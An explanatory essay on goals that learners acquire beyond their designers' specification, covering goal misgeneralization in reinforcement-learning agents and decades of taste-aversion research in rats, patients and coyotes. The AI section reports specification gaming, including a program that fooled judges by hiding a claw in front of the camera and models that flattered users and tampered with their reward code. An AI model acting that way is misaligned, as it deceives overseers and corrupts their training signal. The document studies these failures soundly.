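# Goals that learning systems acquire beyond those their designers specified

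## What it means for a learner to acquire a goal of its own

Animals and computer programs that learn from experience sometimes come to pursue outcomes that nothing in their original make-up specified. A rat that eats soap and falls ill within a few hours will refuse soap from then on, even if an infection caused the illness, as Ruth Garrett Millikan (1990) pointed out in *Truth Rules and Hoverflies*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a video game in which it scored by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program mostly ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end.

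The rat and the program both acquired their aims through experience. A rat's genes contain nothing about soap in particular, and no engineer made reaching the right-hand end of the level a goal. AI researchers care about such cases because a program can pursue the wrong aim very competently, and philosophers of biology care because these cases bear on what it takes for anything to have a purpose.

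### Designers, specifications and learners

The same terms can describe both the rat and the program. The *designer* is whatever shaped the learner, which is a team of engineers for the program and natural selection for the rat. Natural selection doesn't intend or foresee anything, so calling it a designer is only a figure of speech. "Design" is shorthand for a history in which rats whose bodies tied illness to the taste of a recent meal left more offspring than rats whose bodies did not. The *specification* is the criterion by which the designer shapes the learner. Engineers use a scoring rule or written instructions, while the criterion for natural selection is reproductive success.

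*Learning* is a lasting change that experience produces in the learner. Some flexible behaviour doesn't involve learning. A male hoverfly chasing a female adjusts his turn to the speed of her image across his eye, but, as Millikan notes, nothing in his body changes permanently. A rat's nervous system, by contrast, has to change before the rat can avoid soap. *Training* is learning that engineers arrange. They run a program through many situations, adjusting it as they go, and then usually stop adjusting it and put it to use.

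In reinforcement learning, the method behind the coin program, the adjustments depend on a number called the *reward*, which arrives after the program has acted. The procedure strengthens whatever behaviour preceded high numbers. What it adjusts is the *policy*, the mapping from what the program observes to what it does next. (Researchers call a program that observes and acts in this way an *agent*.)

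Reward is a signal that the training procedure uses to alter the policy. Once training stops, the policy runs on whatever tendencies it has picked up. Textbooks often describe reward as the agent's goal, which is convenient for the mathematics but can mislead about what training produces. Langosco and colleagues conclude that training a program on some reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. It may instead pursue a *proxy*, which is something that accompanied the specified outcome during learning but may not accompany it later. For example, the right-hand end of the level was a proxy for the coin, and the taste of a recent meal is a proxy for poison.

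A *learned goal* is an outcome that a learner's behaviour becomes organised to bring about through the learner's own experience. The outcome can be avoiding something, such as keeping soap out of the stomach. A learned goal is *unintended* if the designer did not want it or did not foresee it. Every goal an animal learns is trivially unintended by this definition, because natural selection has no foresight, so it is more informative to ask whether avoiding soap still helps the rat to survive and breed.

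### How to tell what a system is after

It is easy to ascribe goals to almost anything. Tugby suggests in *Teleology* that even thermostats and house plants are arguably goal-directed systems, though he adds that scientists who talk about functions do not imply that every such system is a purposeful agent. Ascribing a goal becomes useful when a system's behaviour keeps producing the same outcome as circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the contrasting case of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If someone widens the pipe, the rock does not adapt to keep blocking the water.

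"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. If the two cheese probabilities are swapped, these payoffs swap too. A mouse that is after cheese will then start stepping left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change, while a mouse that simply likes the right-hand square will keep stepping right.

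Changing the ice tests whether the mouse has a goal or only a habit. Suppose the cheese is back on the right, but the ice now carries the mouse in the opposite direction to its step three times in four. The mouse that wants cheese and the mouse that likes the right-hand square should both step left to land on the right. A mouse with only a habit of stepping right will keep stepping right.

The basic test is to find a situation in which two candidate goals call for different actions and see which one the system follows. In the coin agent's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" called for the same moves, so watching it play those levels could not show which goal it had learned. Moving the coin made the two goals call for different moves. A similar test works for rats. After falling ill, they avoid foods that taste like the earlier meal, but not foods that merely look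 like it or are in the same place, so they have learned to avoid the taste.

Researchers disagree about how much a system must adapt to count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues require that it would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A thermostat fails this requirement because it would carry on as before if its heater were converted to cool the room. A trained program generally fails it too once its engineers have frozen its policy. They conclude that the agent is the thermostat together with the people who would have designed it differently for such a heater, or the program together with its training process.

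By that standard the frozen coin agent has no goal of its own, which seems too strict. It still gets past obstacles in levels it has never seen, and anyone who knows that it heads for the right-hand end can predict where it will finish without studying the layout. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a weaker standard that fits this case. A program's behaviour is consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well, and nothing inside the program has to represent the goal or desire it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define a more demanding notion. A policy has an "internally represented goal" if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether the behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. They write that it is an open question how far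 programs without a built-in planner do this. A learned goal in the sense defined above only has to meet the weaker standard, so finding one does not prove that the learner plans.

Testing a system in changed circumstances also has weaknesses. It compares only the goals that somebody has thought of. The coin agent's behaviour fits "go to the tall wall" as well as "go right", because a wall stood at the end of every training level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favour "go right". A system that fails the test may have the goal but lack the skill, and a capable system might pass because good behaviour happens to serve some other aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give these last two problems as reasons for examining a system's internal workings alongside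 its behaviour. They also hold that the field still has no established, reliable method for attributing goals to agents.

### Four things that look alike

When a learner does something its designer did not want, there are several quite different explanations, and people often run them together.

- The designer wrote a bad specification. Human judges once rewarded a program for grabbing a ball with a claw, and, as Ngo and colleagues recount, it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.
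- The learner acquired a goal that fits a sound specification only in the situations it met while learning. The coin agent is the standard example.
- The learner has an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues as a means to something else. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, mention writing an insightful blog post in order to gain subscribers.
- The behaviour is a habit or a mistake and serves no goal. Shah and colleagues turned one trained agent's view of its surroundings upside down, and it simply got stuck near the top of the map.

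Researchers call the claw case *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*, and the coin case *goal misgeneralization*. The difference lies in where things went wrong. Shah and colleagues separate what the designers wish for, the blueprint they actually build with, and the behaviour that results. With the claw, the wish and the blueprint came apart: the judges wanted a grasp and rewarded the look of one, so even a program that satisfied the blueprint perfectly would have disappointed them. With the coin, the blueprint was fine. Every reward the agent received was correct, and the same rule would have been correct on the altered levels. But the training levels left it open which of two goals the rewards were for. (Natural selection has no wishes. An animal therefore cannot suffer from a badly written specification, and the only gap to look for is the one between what selection favoured and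 what the animal now does.)

Researchers differ on how to separate specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces specification gaming to a flawed specification and goal misgeneralization to one that leaves several goals open, as Shah and colleagues do. Bengio and colleagues count under-specification as a common cause of *mis*specification, so their category of misspecification includes some cases that the others would call goal misgeneralization.

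Even with fixed definitions, real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT was an early language model (a program trained to continue text) that OpenAI trained further on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training. If they actually preferred answers like that one, the fault was in the specification. Shah and colleagues leave the question open, and settling it would require knowing what the raters had rewarded.

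The two failures can also occur together. The Google DeepMind document describes models that learned to game their training in small ways, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and then occasionally tampered with the code that computed their reward.

An instrumental goal should disappear once pursuing it stops being useful, which gives a way to test for one. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small text mazes. In one version, a locked door blocked the route and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached its destination in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another version, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in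 67.3% of runs.

This model probably does not have a robust goal of collecting keys, since it left the key alone in five of the six runs with no door. It still showed some attraction to keys, perhaps partly because the instructions had explained what the key symbol meant. This looks more like a distraction than a second goal, though no agreed threshold separates the two.

Since the 1980s, animal psychologists have tested whether a behaviour is a habit by making its outcome undesirable and checking whether the behaviour continues. They teach a rat to work for food, then pair that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments, a rat that then carries on as before is acting from habit, while one that stops was working to get the food.

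*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version. The experimenters let mice drink one flavour of a nutrition drink for 45 minutes, then gave them a lever that produced nothing during the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour the lever used to deliver than after drinking a different one, so they were pressing for the drink. Such actions can become habits with long repetition, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. The same lever press may therefore serve a goal early in training but not later.

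### What there is to find out

Learned goals raise three questions. The first is how they arise, and in particular why a learner settles on one goal when others would have fitted its experience equally well. The second is whether they are *norms*, meaning standards by which behaviour can succeed or fail regardless of what the system is disposed to do. When the coin agent runs past the coin, it fails by the standard of the reward. If it then gets stuck halfway along the level, it may also have failed by a standard of its own, or an observer may only have found a convenient summary of what it usually does. Millikan argues that the standard is real for the rat, and that avoiding soap becomes one of its biological purposes. It is much less clear whether anything similar is true of a program. The third question is a practical one about what can be predicted in untried situations from a learner's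 history, or from a goal already identified in it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has different limits. In animal experiments, the researcher controls both the meal and the illness and can therefore isolate what the animal learned, but the results may not carry over to machines that learn by other means. Observations of patients and wild animals can show that the same thing happens outside the laboratory, but the observer doesn't know what else was going on. Philosophers can work out by argument what would make a learned goal a purpose, but not whether a given rat or program has learned one. Formal models show that learned goals would drift from the specification under stated assumptions, but someone still has to check those assumptions. Human beings, who tend to care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants, are the most familiar case,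 but they are one species, and nobody can rerun its history. Researchers can rerun training experiments on artificial agents at will and build in the ambiguity on purpose. However, Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so those examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. Observing AI systems in ordinary use avoids this artificiality, but outsiders seldom have the training record, and without it they will often struggle to tell a learned goal from a badly written specification or a plain mistake.

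## Laboratory experiments on taste aversions learned from illness

In the early 1950s John Garcia, a psychologist at the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory in San Francisco, was studying the effects of radiation on rats. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), he noticed that irradiated rats later refused water from the plastic bottles used in the radiation chamber but drank from glass ones. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste that the rats had connected with being ill.

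Garcia, Donald Kimeldorf and Robert Koelling published a test of this idea in 1955, using saccharin, a sweetener that rats like. *The use of ionizing radiation as a motivating stimulus*, a review of the early experiments, describes the design. Some rats drank saccharin-flavoured water and others drank tap water during a six-hour session in which they received 57 roentgens of gamma radiation, 30 roentgens, or none. All six groups then chose between saccharin and tap water in their home cages. The rats that had drunk saccharin under radiation avoided it, more strongly after the higher dose, and the effect of this single session lasted more than four weeks. The other groups, including the rats that had drunk tap water under radiation, still strongly preferred saccharin, so radiation alone did not make rats avoid saccharin.

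The aversion seems to depend mainly on what happens in the gut. A dose of 54 roentgens to the abdomen reduced the preference for saccharin, which was itself harmless, while the same dose to the head, chest or pelvis had no appreciable effect.

### Taste goes with illness, light and noise with shock

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats associate illness with sights and sounds as easily as with tastes. When a thirsty rat licked a drinking spout, it got saccharin-flavoured water and set off a flashing light and a clicking noise. The experimenters then made some rats ill with radiation or an injection of lithium chloride, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and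 noise, and the shocked rats showed the opposite pattern.

This crossover rules out two explanations. If tastes were more noticeable than lights and noises, the shocked rats should have avoided the taste too. If illness were a harsher punishment than shock, the rats that had been ill should have avoided every cue more than the shocked rats did. Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, describes a second version with food pellets, in which shock made hungry rats avoid pellets of a particular size and illness made them avoid pellets of a particular flavour. Psychologists call the effect *selective association*.

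### Learning across a gap of hours

Garcia, Frank Ervin and Koelling reported in the same year that rats also learn the aversion when the illness comes well after the taste. They gave rats sweet water and injected a nausea-inducing drug after various delays. Garcia recalled that delays of up to 30 minutes hardly weakened the aversion, and American Scientist reports that rats still acquired one when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink. Delays mattered just as little when the consequence was good. Rats short of thiamine (vitamin B1) drank more saccharin after it had been followed by a thiamine injection, even when the injection came 30 minutes later.

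James Smith and David Roll tried much longer delays in 1967. Spector (2019), in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*, reports that they trained thirsty rats to drink for 20 minutes a day and then one day replaced the water with saccharin solution. Different groups received 100 roentgens of X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours after they finished drinking, and control groups went through the same routine with the X-rays off. In a 48-hour choice between saccharin and water, even the 12-hour group drank less saccharin than its controls, though the difference was only marginally significant. With sugar in place of saccharin, the longest delay that produced an aversion was 6 hours, which is the safer figure.

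The true gap between taste and illness was probably longer still. In *Time course of radiation-induced taste aversion conditioning*, Carroll and Smith exposed rats to 100 roentgens of gamma radiation and then let them drink saccharin. The rats began drinking less than unexposed rats about 90 minutes after the exposure, which suggests that the sickness takes about that long to develop.

### Why learning theorists objected

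These results contradicted the learning theory of the time. Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream* identifies three principles that they broke: a cue and its consequence must occur close together in time, they must occur together repeatedly, and any cue an animal can perceive should be as easy to connect with a given consequence as any other. A Macmillan textbook quotes the psychologist Gregory Kimble stating the third principle without qualification in 1956. The rats, however, could learn from a single experience, even when the illness came hours later, and they connected illness with tastes far more easily than with lights.

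The theory's requirement that events be close in time explained how an animal picks out the right cause. A rat that becomes ill three hours after a meal has seen, heard and smelled many things since, and if learning favoured the most recent events, it should associate the illness with one of those. Experiments with lights and sounds had found little or no learning when the delay was longer than a few seconds. One researcher who had spent years on delayed reward said publicly that Garcia's findings were "no more likely than birdshit in a cuckoo clock". *Science* and the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology* both rejected the two 1966 papers, which came out in a less prestigious journal.

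Some of the criticism was reasonable. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the light-and-noise experiment had no control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of any taste for a while, even if the rat has not connected illness with a particular taste. M. E. Bitterman, a specialist in comparing learning across species, raised this objection in *Science* in 1975. Garcia replied that the 1955 experiment already contained the necessary comparison, since the rats that had drunk tap water under radiation did not develop an aversion to saccharin.

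This reply covered taste and illness but not the crossover. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested in 1976 that illness might make rats temporarily more sensitive to tastes, while shock made them more sensitive to sights and sounds. This could produce the crossover even if the rats had learned no connection between a cue and its consequence. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that this sensitivity does occur but is brief. Illness made rats wary of a new taste 35 minutes later but not 6 hours later, and shock made them wary of lights and noises immediately afterwards but not after 5 minutes.

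Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment, published in 1981, in which temporary sensitivity could not explain the result. On the first day, each rat licked a spout once, which produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received lithium, a shock or a harmless injection of salt water. On the second day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and the rats that had been shocked got lithium, so both groups had experienced both. The experimenters waited until the sixth day to test them. Rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it and the saccharin if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the light with illness or the saccharin with shock.

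This is strong evidence for selective association, but it comes from few experiments for such a well-known effect. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full set of comparisons, five of them from his own laboratory, compared with about three thousand reports on taste aversion in general.

Bitterman also objected, and repeated in 2006, that food stays in the gut after an animal swallows it, so the experimenter does not control the real interval between food and illness. The objection has some merit. According to American Scientist, rats can detect tastes in the intestine and learn aversions to them, so a rat may still be sensing a meal well after its last mouthful. This could shorten the real interval in some experiments, but it is unlikely to explain aversions learned when illness came six hours or more after a drink of saccharin or sugar water.

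### An inherited rule with acquired contents

Experiments with rat pups suggest that selective association is inborn. Adult rats could have learned it, since every meal they have eaten gave them a taste followed by sensations in the gut. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested pups. They put saccharin into the pups' mouths or placed them on a cardboard surface, then gave them lithium or a shock to the skin. At five days old, and even at one day old, pups learned to avoid the taste after illness and the cardboard after shock, but not the reverse. The one-day-old pups had had very little chance to learn this pattern from experience.

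Rats learn selectively before they can learn over long delays. One-day-old pups learned the taste aversion when the injection came immediately, but not when it came 30 minutes later. This is a problem for the psychologist Sam Revusky's theory that selective association explains learning over hours. On his account, sights and sounds during the delay do not interfere because rats do not connect them with illness. The pups were already selective but still could not learn over the delay, so they evidently needed something more. Domjan reports that the ability to learn over long delays appears at about the same age as other forms of short-term memory.

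Other species connect illness with different cues. In 1971 Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral compared rats with bobwhite quail, using a drug that made the animals ill half an hour after they drank. Both species learned in one trial to avoid flavoured water. Only the quail also learned to avoid unflavoured water darkened with vegetable dye, and colour affected them even more than taste. This makes sense for a bird that finds its food largely by sight. Gaston (1980) found that chicks relied even more on colour. They avoided coloured sugar water because of its colour and learned no aversion when only its taste was new.

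Garcia describes an Australian experiment in which poisoned pigeons learned to avoid salty water well but blue water poorly. The difference between species is therefore not simply that birds rely on colour and mammals on taste. The experiments with adult birds also leave open how much of each bird's bias comes from its own experience of feeding. For rats, the results with pups make inheritance a much better explanation than experience.

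Rats inherit a rule for learning, roughly "if you become ill, avoid what you recently tasted". They like saccharin until illness follows it, and an experimenter can turn them against nearly any flavour in the same way. Garcia first did this by accident, with the taste that a plastic bottle gives to water. The aversion to a particular taste is a *derived rule*, a rule that an individual acquires by applying an inborn rule for learning to its own experience.

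### What the aversion covers

An aversion that applied only to an exact copy of the original food would give little protection. Garcia and Koelling cited Marvin Nachman's 1963 paper on rats whose learned aversion to lithium chloride extended to other salts. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, cite recent evidence that an aversion begins as a fairly general wariness of tastes and narrows over hours or days to the taste that preceded the illness. An experimenter who tests rats too early may therefore overestimate how far the aversion extends.

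A taste can also strengthen the aversion that rats learn to a smell, an effect called *potentiation*. This is surprising because an animal that meets a strong cue and a weak one together normally learns little about the weak one. Garcia's group found that rats that fell ill after drinking almond-scented water barely learned to avoid it, but if the water was also sweet, they afterwards strongly avoided almond-scented water with no sweetener. In a larger experiment with 28 groups of rats, an odour alone became aversive if illness followed at once, but not if it came 30 minutes later. If a taste had accompanied the odour, the rats later avoided the odour on its own even when illness had come two hours afterwards.

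Taste can also help animals learn to avoid food by sight. Garcia's colleagues fed hawks a black mouse and then made them ill, and the hawks refused both black mice and white mice. When the black mouse also had a distinctive taste, the hawks recoiled from the next black mouse on sight but ate white ones eagerly. The hawks seem to have used taste to learn which mice to avoid, and colour to recognise them without taking a bite. When blue water was also salty, the pigeons learned to avoid it by colour in the same way.

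If an animal has met two cues together and later falls ill after only one of them, it may avoid the other as well, an effect called *sensory preconditioning*. The experiment with 28 groups ruled this out as an explanation of potentiation. Andrea Tracy, whose work American Scientist describes, found that an aversion to a nutrient infused into the gut can extend to the same nutrient taken by mouth. She let rats drink a flavour while she infused fat or carbohydrate directly into their intestines, and followed one of the two combinations with illness. The rats later avoided the flavour from that combination. They also drank less of the nutrient when they were first offered it by mouth, although they had not tasted it during training.

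Animals are usually less likely to develop an aversion to a familiar food. Zimmerman and colleagues gave mice grape-flavoured Kool-Aid and injected them with lithium chloride 30 minutes later. Mice that had never tasted the drink developed a strong aversion, while mice that had drunk it on the four previous days still preferred it to water. *Inhibitory Effect of Preirradiation Saccharin Habituation on Conditioned Avoidance Behavior* describes a similar test on rats, some of which drank saccharin for six days before being irradiated. On one account, an animal that drinks something and stays well gradually learns that the taste is safe. This would also explain why longer delays between drinking and illness produce weaker aversions, since a rat still healthy hours after a drink would already have begun to treat it as harmless.

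Familiarity gives only partial protection against learned aversions, as Garcia insisted. Rats have learned aversions to familiar fluids and hawks to familiar prey. In the 1955 experiment, the rats that had drunk tap water under radiation came to avoid tap water, but Garcia and his colleagues left this out of their report because they feared nobody would believe it.

Rats sometimes do take account of where a food was or what it looked like. In the thesis *Conditioned Food Aversions*, rats regularly drank sugar water in one place and plain water in another. The experimenter then gave them sugar water in the plain-water place and poisoned them. Afterwards they drank much less sugar water in that place, but only slightly less in the place where they had always had it. They kept drinking plain water in the plain-water place as before, so they were mainly avoiding the combination of taste and place.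 Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that rats learn to avoid the look of food after illness, and more strongly than they learn to avoid the look of the bin or the chamber that held it. The light and clicking noise in the 1966 experiment were not properties of the food, so that experiment probably made rats seem worse at using their eyes than they are.

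What a rat learns is therefore better described as avoiding a taste, especially a new one, together with the smells and sights of the same food, and perhaps only in places where that taste was unexpected, than as simply avoiding anything that tastes the same. Two rats can both refuse saccharin in the standard test and still have learned different things, which would show only if someone changed the smell, the colour or the cage.

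### How the brain connects a flavour with a later illness

For decades, nobody could explain how the brain connects a taste with an illness that begins long after the taste has gone. Zimmerman and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on recordings and experiments in mice. They compared activity across the whole brain in mice new to the flavour of Kool-Aid and mice already familiar with it. One network in the amygdala, a group of structures deep in the brain that is important for learning about danger, responded more to the new flavour while the mice drank, while they were ill, and when they tasted it again days later. The researchers then implanted probes in one part of this network, the central amygdala, and followed individual neurons through all three stages.

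1. The mouse drinks an unfamiliar flavour. In the recordings, 34% of central amygdala neurons became more active, compared with 11% for water and 17% for a familiar flavour. The activity of an enzyme called PKA, which can make neurons more excitable, also rose for tens of seconds. A familiar flavour had little effect on it.
2. The mouse stops drinking, and the neurons quieten down. They do not bridge the delay by continuing to fire.
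3. About half an hour later, the mouse begins to feel ill. Signals from the gut activate a group of cells in the hindbrain called CGRP neurons, which connect directly to the central amygdala.
4. The CGRP neurons reactivate the same amygdala neurons that had responded to the new flavour, and have much less effect on neurons that had responded to water.
5. The reactivation strengthens the neurons' response to the flavour. When the mouse tastes it again days later, the neurons that received the strongest signal from the CGRP neurons respond more than they did the first time. If no illness follows, the response to the flavour weakens until it resembles the response to water.

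Several experiments support the role of the CGRP neurons. Stimulating them with light 30 minutes after the mice drank produced an aversion without lithium chloride, again only if the flavour was new. Inhibiting their connections to the central amygdala during the illness weakened but did not abolish the learning, probably because the neurons also send signals elsewhere. When the researchers destroyed the CGRP neurons, illness no longer selectively reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned the aversion less well.

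The evidence that reactivation itself causes the learning is weaker. Destroying the CGRP neurons removes the main signal that the animal is ill, which should impair learning whether or not reactivation matters. A more direct test would leave that signal intact and block only the amygdala neurons that had responded to the flavour. It is also unclear how those neurons remain ready for half an hour. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the rise in PKA marks them, but they measured it only for tens of seconds and presume that its later effects last much longer. They compared a new flavour with water, so they did not test how well the mechanism would pick out one of two new flavours. Their delay of 30 minutes is also far shorter than the six hours over which Smith and Roll's rats could learn.

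Other work suggests that, as well as signaling illness, the CGRP neurons contribute while the animal is still eating, and not only in the third step of the sequence. In *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, experimenters silenced these neurons while mice were licking up a liquid food. The mice ate the same amount as before, whether they were hungry or not, but they needed the neurons' activity to learn about tastes. Zimmerman and colleagues note that, after an aversion has formed, the response to the avoided taste in the taste area of the cortex becomes more like the response to tastes that animals dislike from birth.

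### From avoidance to purpose

The change in the cortex fits how rats behave. Rats that had been ill after tasting saccharin gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins when Miller put it into their mouths. Rats that had learned to fear a noise froze instead. Garcia concluded that a poisoned rat no longer likes the flavour. On that view, it might refuse saccharin out of disgust, without expecting to become ill. The avoidance is still flexible enough to count as a learned goal in the modest sense, since Miller's rats also kept away from where the spout had been after he removed it. But the experiments do not show whether the rat is avoiding a taste, a feeling of disgust or a future illness, because in every experiment the same behaviour avoids all three.

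Calling the avoidance a purpose adds a standard by which it can succeed or fail. A rat that refuses saccharin avoids the taste that preceded its illness, but it also gives up a harmless drink it used to enjoy. Measuring how much the rat drank, even with more control groups, cannot show whether this was a success or a mistake, because that depends on what the avoidance is for.

Biologists usually answer such questions by looking at a mechanism's evolutionary history. In *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued that selective association and learning over long delays suit the particular problems a rat faces in its environment. Differences between species give this some support. Common vampire bats, which live entirely on blood and would gain little from avoiding their only food, do not learn taste aversions, although related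 bats do. Such a history could explain why rats inherit the rule for learning. But no rat's ancestors were selected for avoiding saccharin, so a philosophical argument, such as Millikan's, is needed to show that the rule's purpose extends to what an individual rat learns by it.

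## Learned aversions in patients and wild animals

Outside the laboratory, the rule that protects rats from poison often turns people against harmless food. The psychologist Martin Seligman recalled eating steak with béarnaise sauce, coming down with stomach flu some hours later, and being unable to stand the sauce afterwards. This is one man's recollection, and nobody can rule out other causes. But similar stories are common enough that psychologists speak of "sauce béarnaise syndrome". *Development of food aversions during illness* (Bernstein, 1994) cites a survey in which 38% of people reported having had at least one food aversion. Two surveys of college students found 65% and 57%.

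### Children who went off an ice cream

Many chemotherapy drugs cause nausea and vomiting, so Ilene Bernstein could test the effect in people without making anyone ill for the purpose. As Roitman (2022), in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*, recounts, she gave some young cancer patients an ice cream called Mapletoff, flavoured with maple and black walnut, shortly before treatment. Others played with a toy instead. She published the results for 41 children in 1978, and Curtis, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, summarise what happened when she offered the ice cream two to four weeks later:

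- Among children who had eaten it before drugs that upset the stomach, 21% chose it again.
- Among children who had received such drugs without eating the ice cream first, 67% chose it.
- Among children who had eaten it and then received either no chemotherapy or a drug that does not upset the stomach, 73% chose it.

Children avoided the Mapletoff ice cream only if they had eaten it before chemotherapy; neither the treatment nor the ice cream alone put them off it. Months later, Bernstein let the children choose between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour, Hawaiian Delight. Those who had eaten Mapletoff before becoming ill ate as much ice cream in total as the others but less Mapletoff, so their aversion was to the flavour rather than to ice cream in general.

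Curtis and colleagues rate the study's quality as poor, partly because of how it selected and compared the children and because it was not blinded. It also had only 41 children in three groups, so each percentage is based on few cases. Still, the gap is large, and Bernstein and a colleague later obtained similar results with adults.

Children can also develop aversions to foods they normally eat. In a later study of 84 young patients, 62.5% of those on drugs that upset the stomach did so, compared with 35.4% of the controls. Children often go off foods for no obvious reason, as some of the controls did, so a doctor who sees one patient refuse eggs after chemotherapy cannot tell whether the treatment is responsible.

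These aversions can do harm during a long illness. Bernstein implanted tumours in rats and gave them an unfamiliar diet. The rats ate less and less of it as the tumours grew, but when she offered them a different food, their intake nearly doubled. Part of their apparent general loss of appetite was an aversion to the only food available. Patients can usually eat something else, and Bernstein left open whether learned aversions contribute much to their weight loss.

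### Knowing better does not help

People often know that the food did not make them sick. Bernstein reports that they develop strong aversions to it anyway, and that rats can acquire aversions even if they are under anaesthetic when the drug takes effect. An aversion therefore doesn't depend on believing that the food is dangerous.

Human patients, unlike rats, can also say why they refuse a food. Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin surveyed people with food allergies. Those whose allergy caused nausea had come to dislike the taste of the food, while those who got hives or mouth sores still liked it and wished they could eat it. Both groups avoided the food, the first because it tasted unpleasant and the second to prevent a reaction. This makes it more plausible that a poisoned rat refuses saccharin out of disgust, as Garcia thought, though this is an inference from people to rats.

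### Giving the aversion something else to attach to

If the mind is going to blame some food for the nausea, a doctor can try to choose which one. In 1987 Broberg and Bernstein gave children coconut and root-beer sweets between a meal and their chemotherapy. According to Geiger and Wolfgram (2013), in *Overshadowing as prevention of anticipatory nausea and vomiting in pediatric cancer patients*, these children were twice as likely as others to eat at least some of a similar test meal later. The sweet served as a scapegoat. Broberg and Bernstein did nothing to the children's tendency to form aversions, and changed only what they had tasted before they felt ill. (AI researchers do something comparable when they alter what a model meets in training and leave its learning procedure alone.)

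Psychologists call this *overshadowing*, and it is the opposite of potentiation. The results may differ because Garcia's rats got the sweet taste and the almond scent in the same drink, whereas the children ate the sweet separately, after the meal. Mixing a substitute flavour into the meal might therefore strengthen the aversion to the meal.

The largest test, *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment* (Mattes, 1994), involved 209 patients. Mattes exposed some of them to a fruit drink, halva or a smell before their first treatments. Patients who came to dislike this substitute formed 30% fewer aversions to their normal foods than patients who did not, or who never received one. Mattes could not control who developed the dislike, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people who form one aversion easily would probably form others easily too, which should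 have made the method look less effective than it was. The bigger limitation is that the method helped only patients who formed an aversion to the substitute.

After several infusions, some chemotherapy patients also begin to feel sick when they see or smell the clinic, before they receive any drug. Two small trials tried to prevent this by giving patients a strong flavour to associate with the sickness instead. In the first, none of eight adults given distinctive drinks developed such nausea, compared with two of eight given water, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, none of the 15 treated children developed it, compared with 13 in the control group. Geiger and Wolfgram, who work at the hospital that ran the second trial, warn that problems with recruitment may have exaggerated its result.

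### Coyotes that refuse the bait and kill the lamb

The same mechanism has made rats harder for pest controllers to poison. A rat that survives a poisoned bait learns to avoid it without recognising the poison. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes how the zoologist Julian Rzóska mixed poison into one food and found that rats soon refused it. When he put the same poison into a different food, the rats readily ate it.

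In the 1970s Carl Gustavson, Garcia and others tried to use such aversions to protect sheep. They fed captive coyotes meat containing lithium chloride. Conservation Evidence's summary *Coyote predation control by aversive conditioning* reports that the coyotes afterwards did not catch and eat live lambs or rabbits. If wild coyotes learned the same aversion, ranchers could leave treated mutton on their land instead of shooting coyotes.

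Other researchers could not reproduce this. In a 1983 experiment in Utah, described by Conservation Evidence, coyotes that had eaten lithium-treated bait took an average of 2.7 days to kill a lamb, the same as coyotes that had eaten untreated bait. Lithium chloride is salty, so one explanation is that coyotes learn to avoid salty meat. But in another pen experiment, trained coyotes refused even untreated bait, so they had learned to avoid the meat itself and not just the salt, yet they still killed live prey as often as untrained coyotes.

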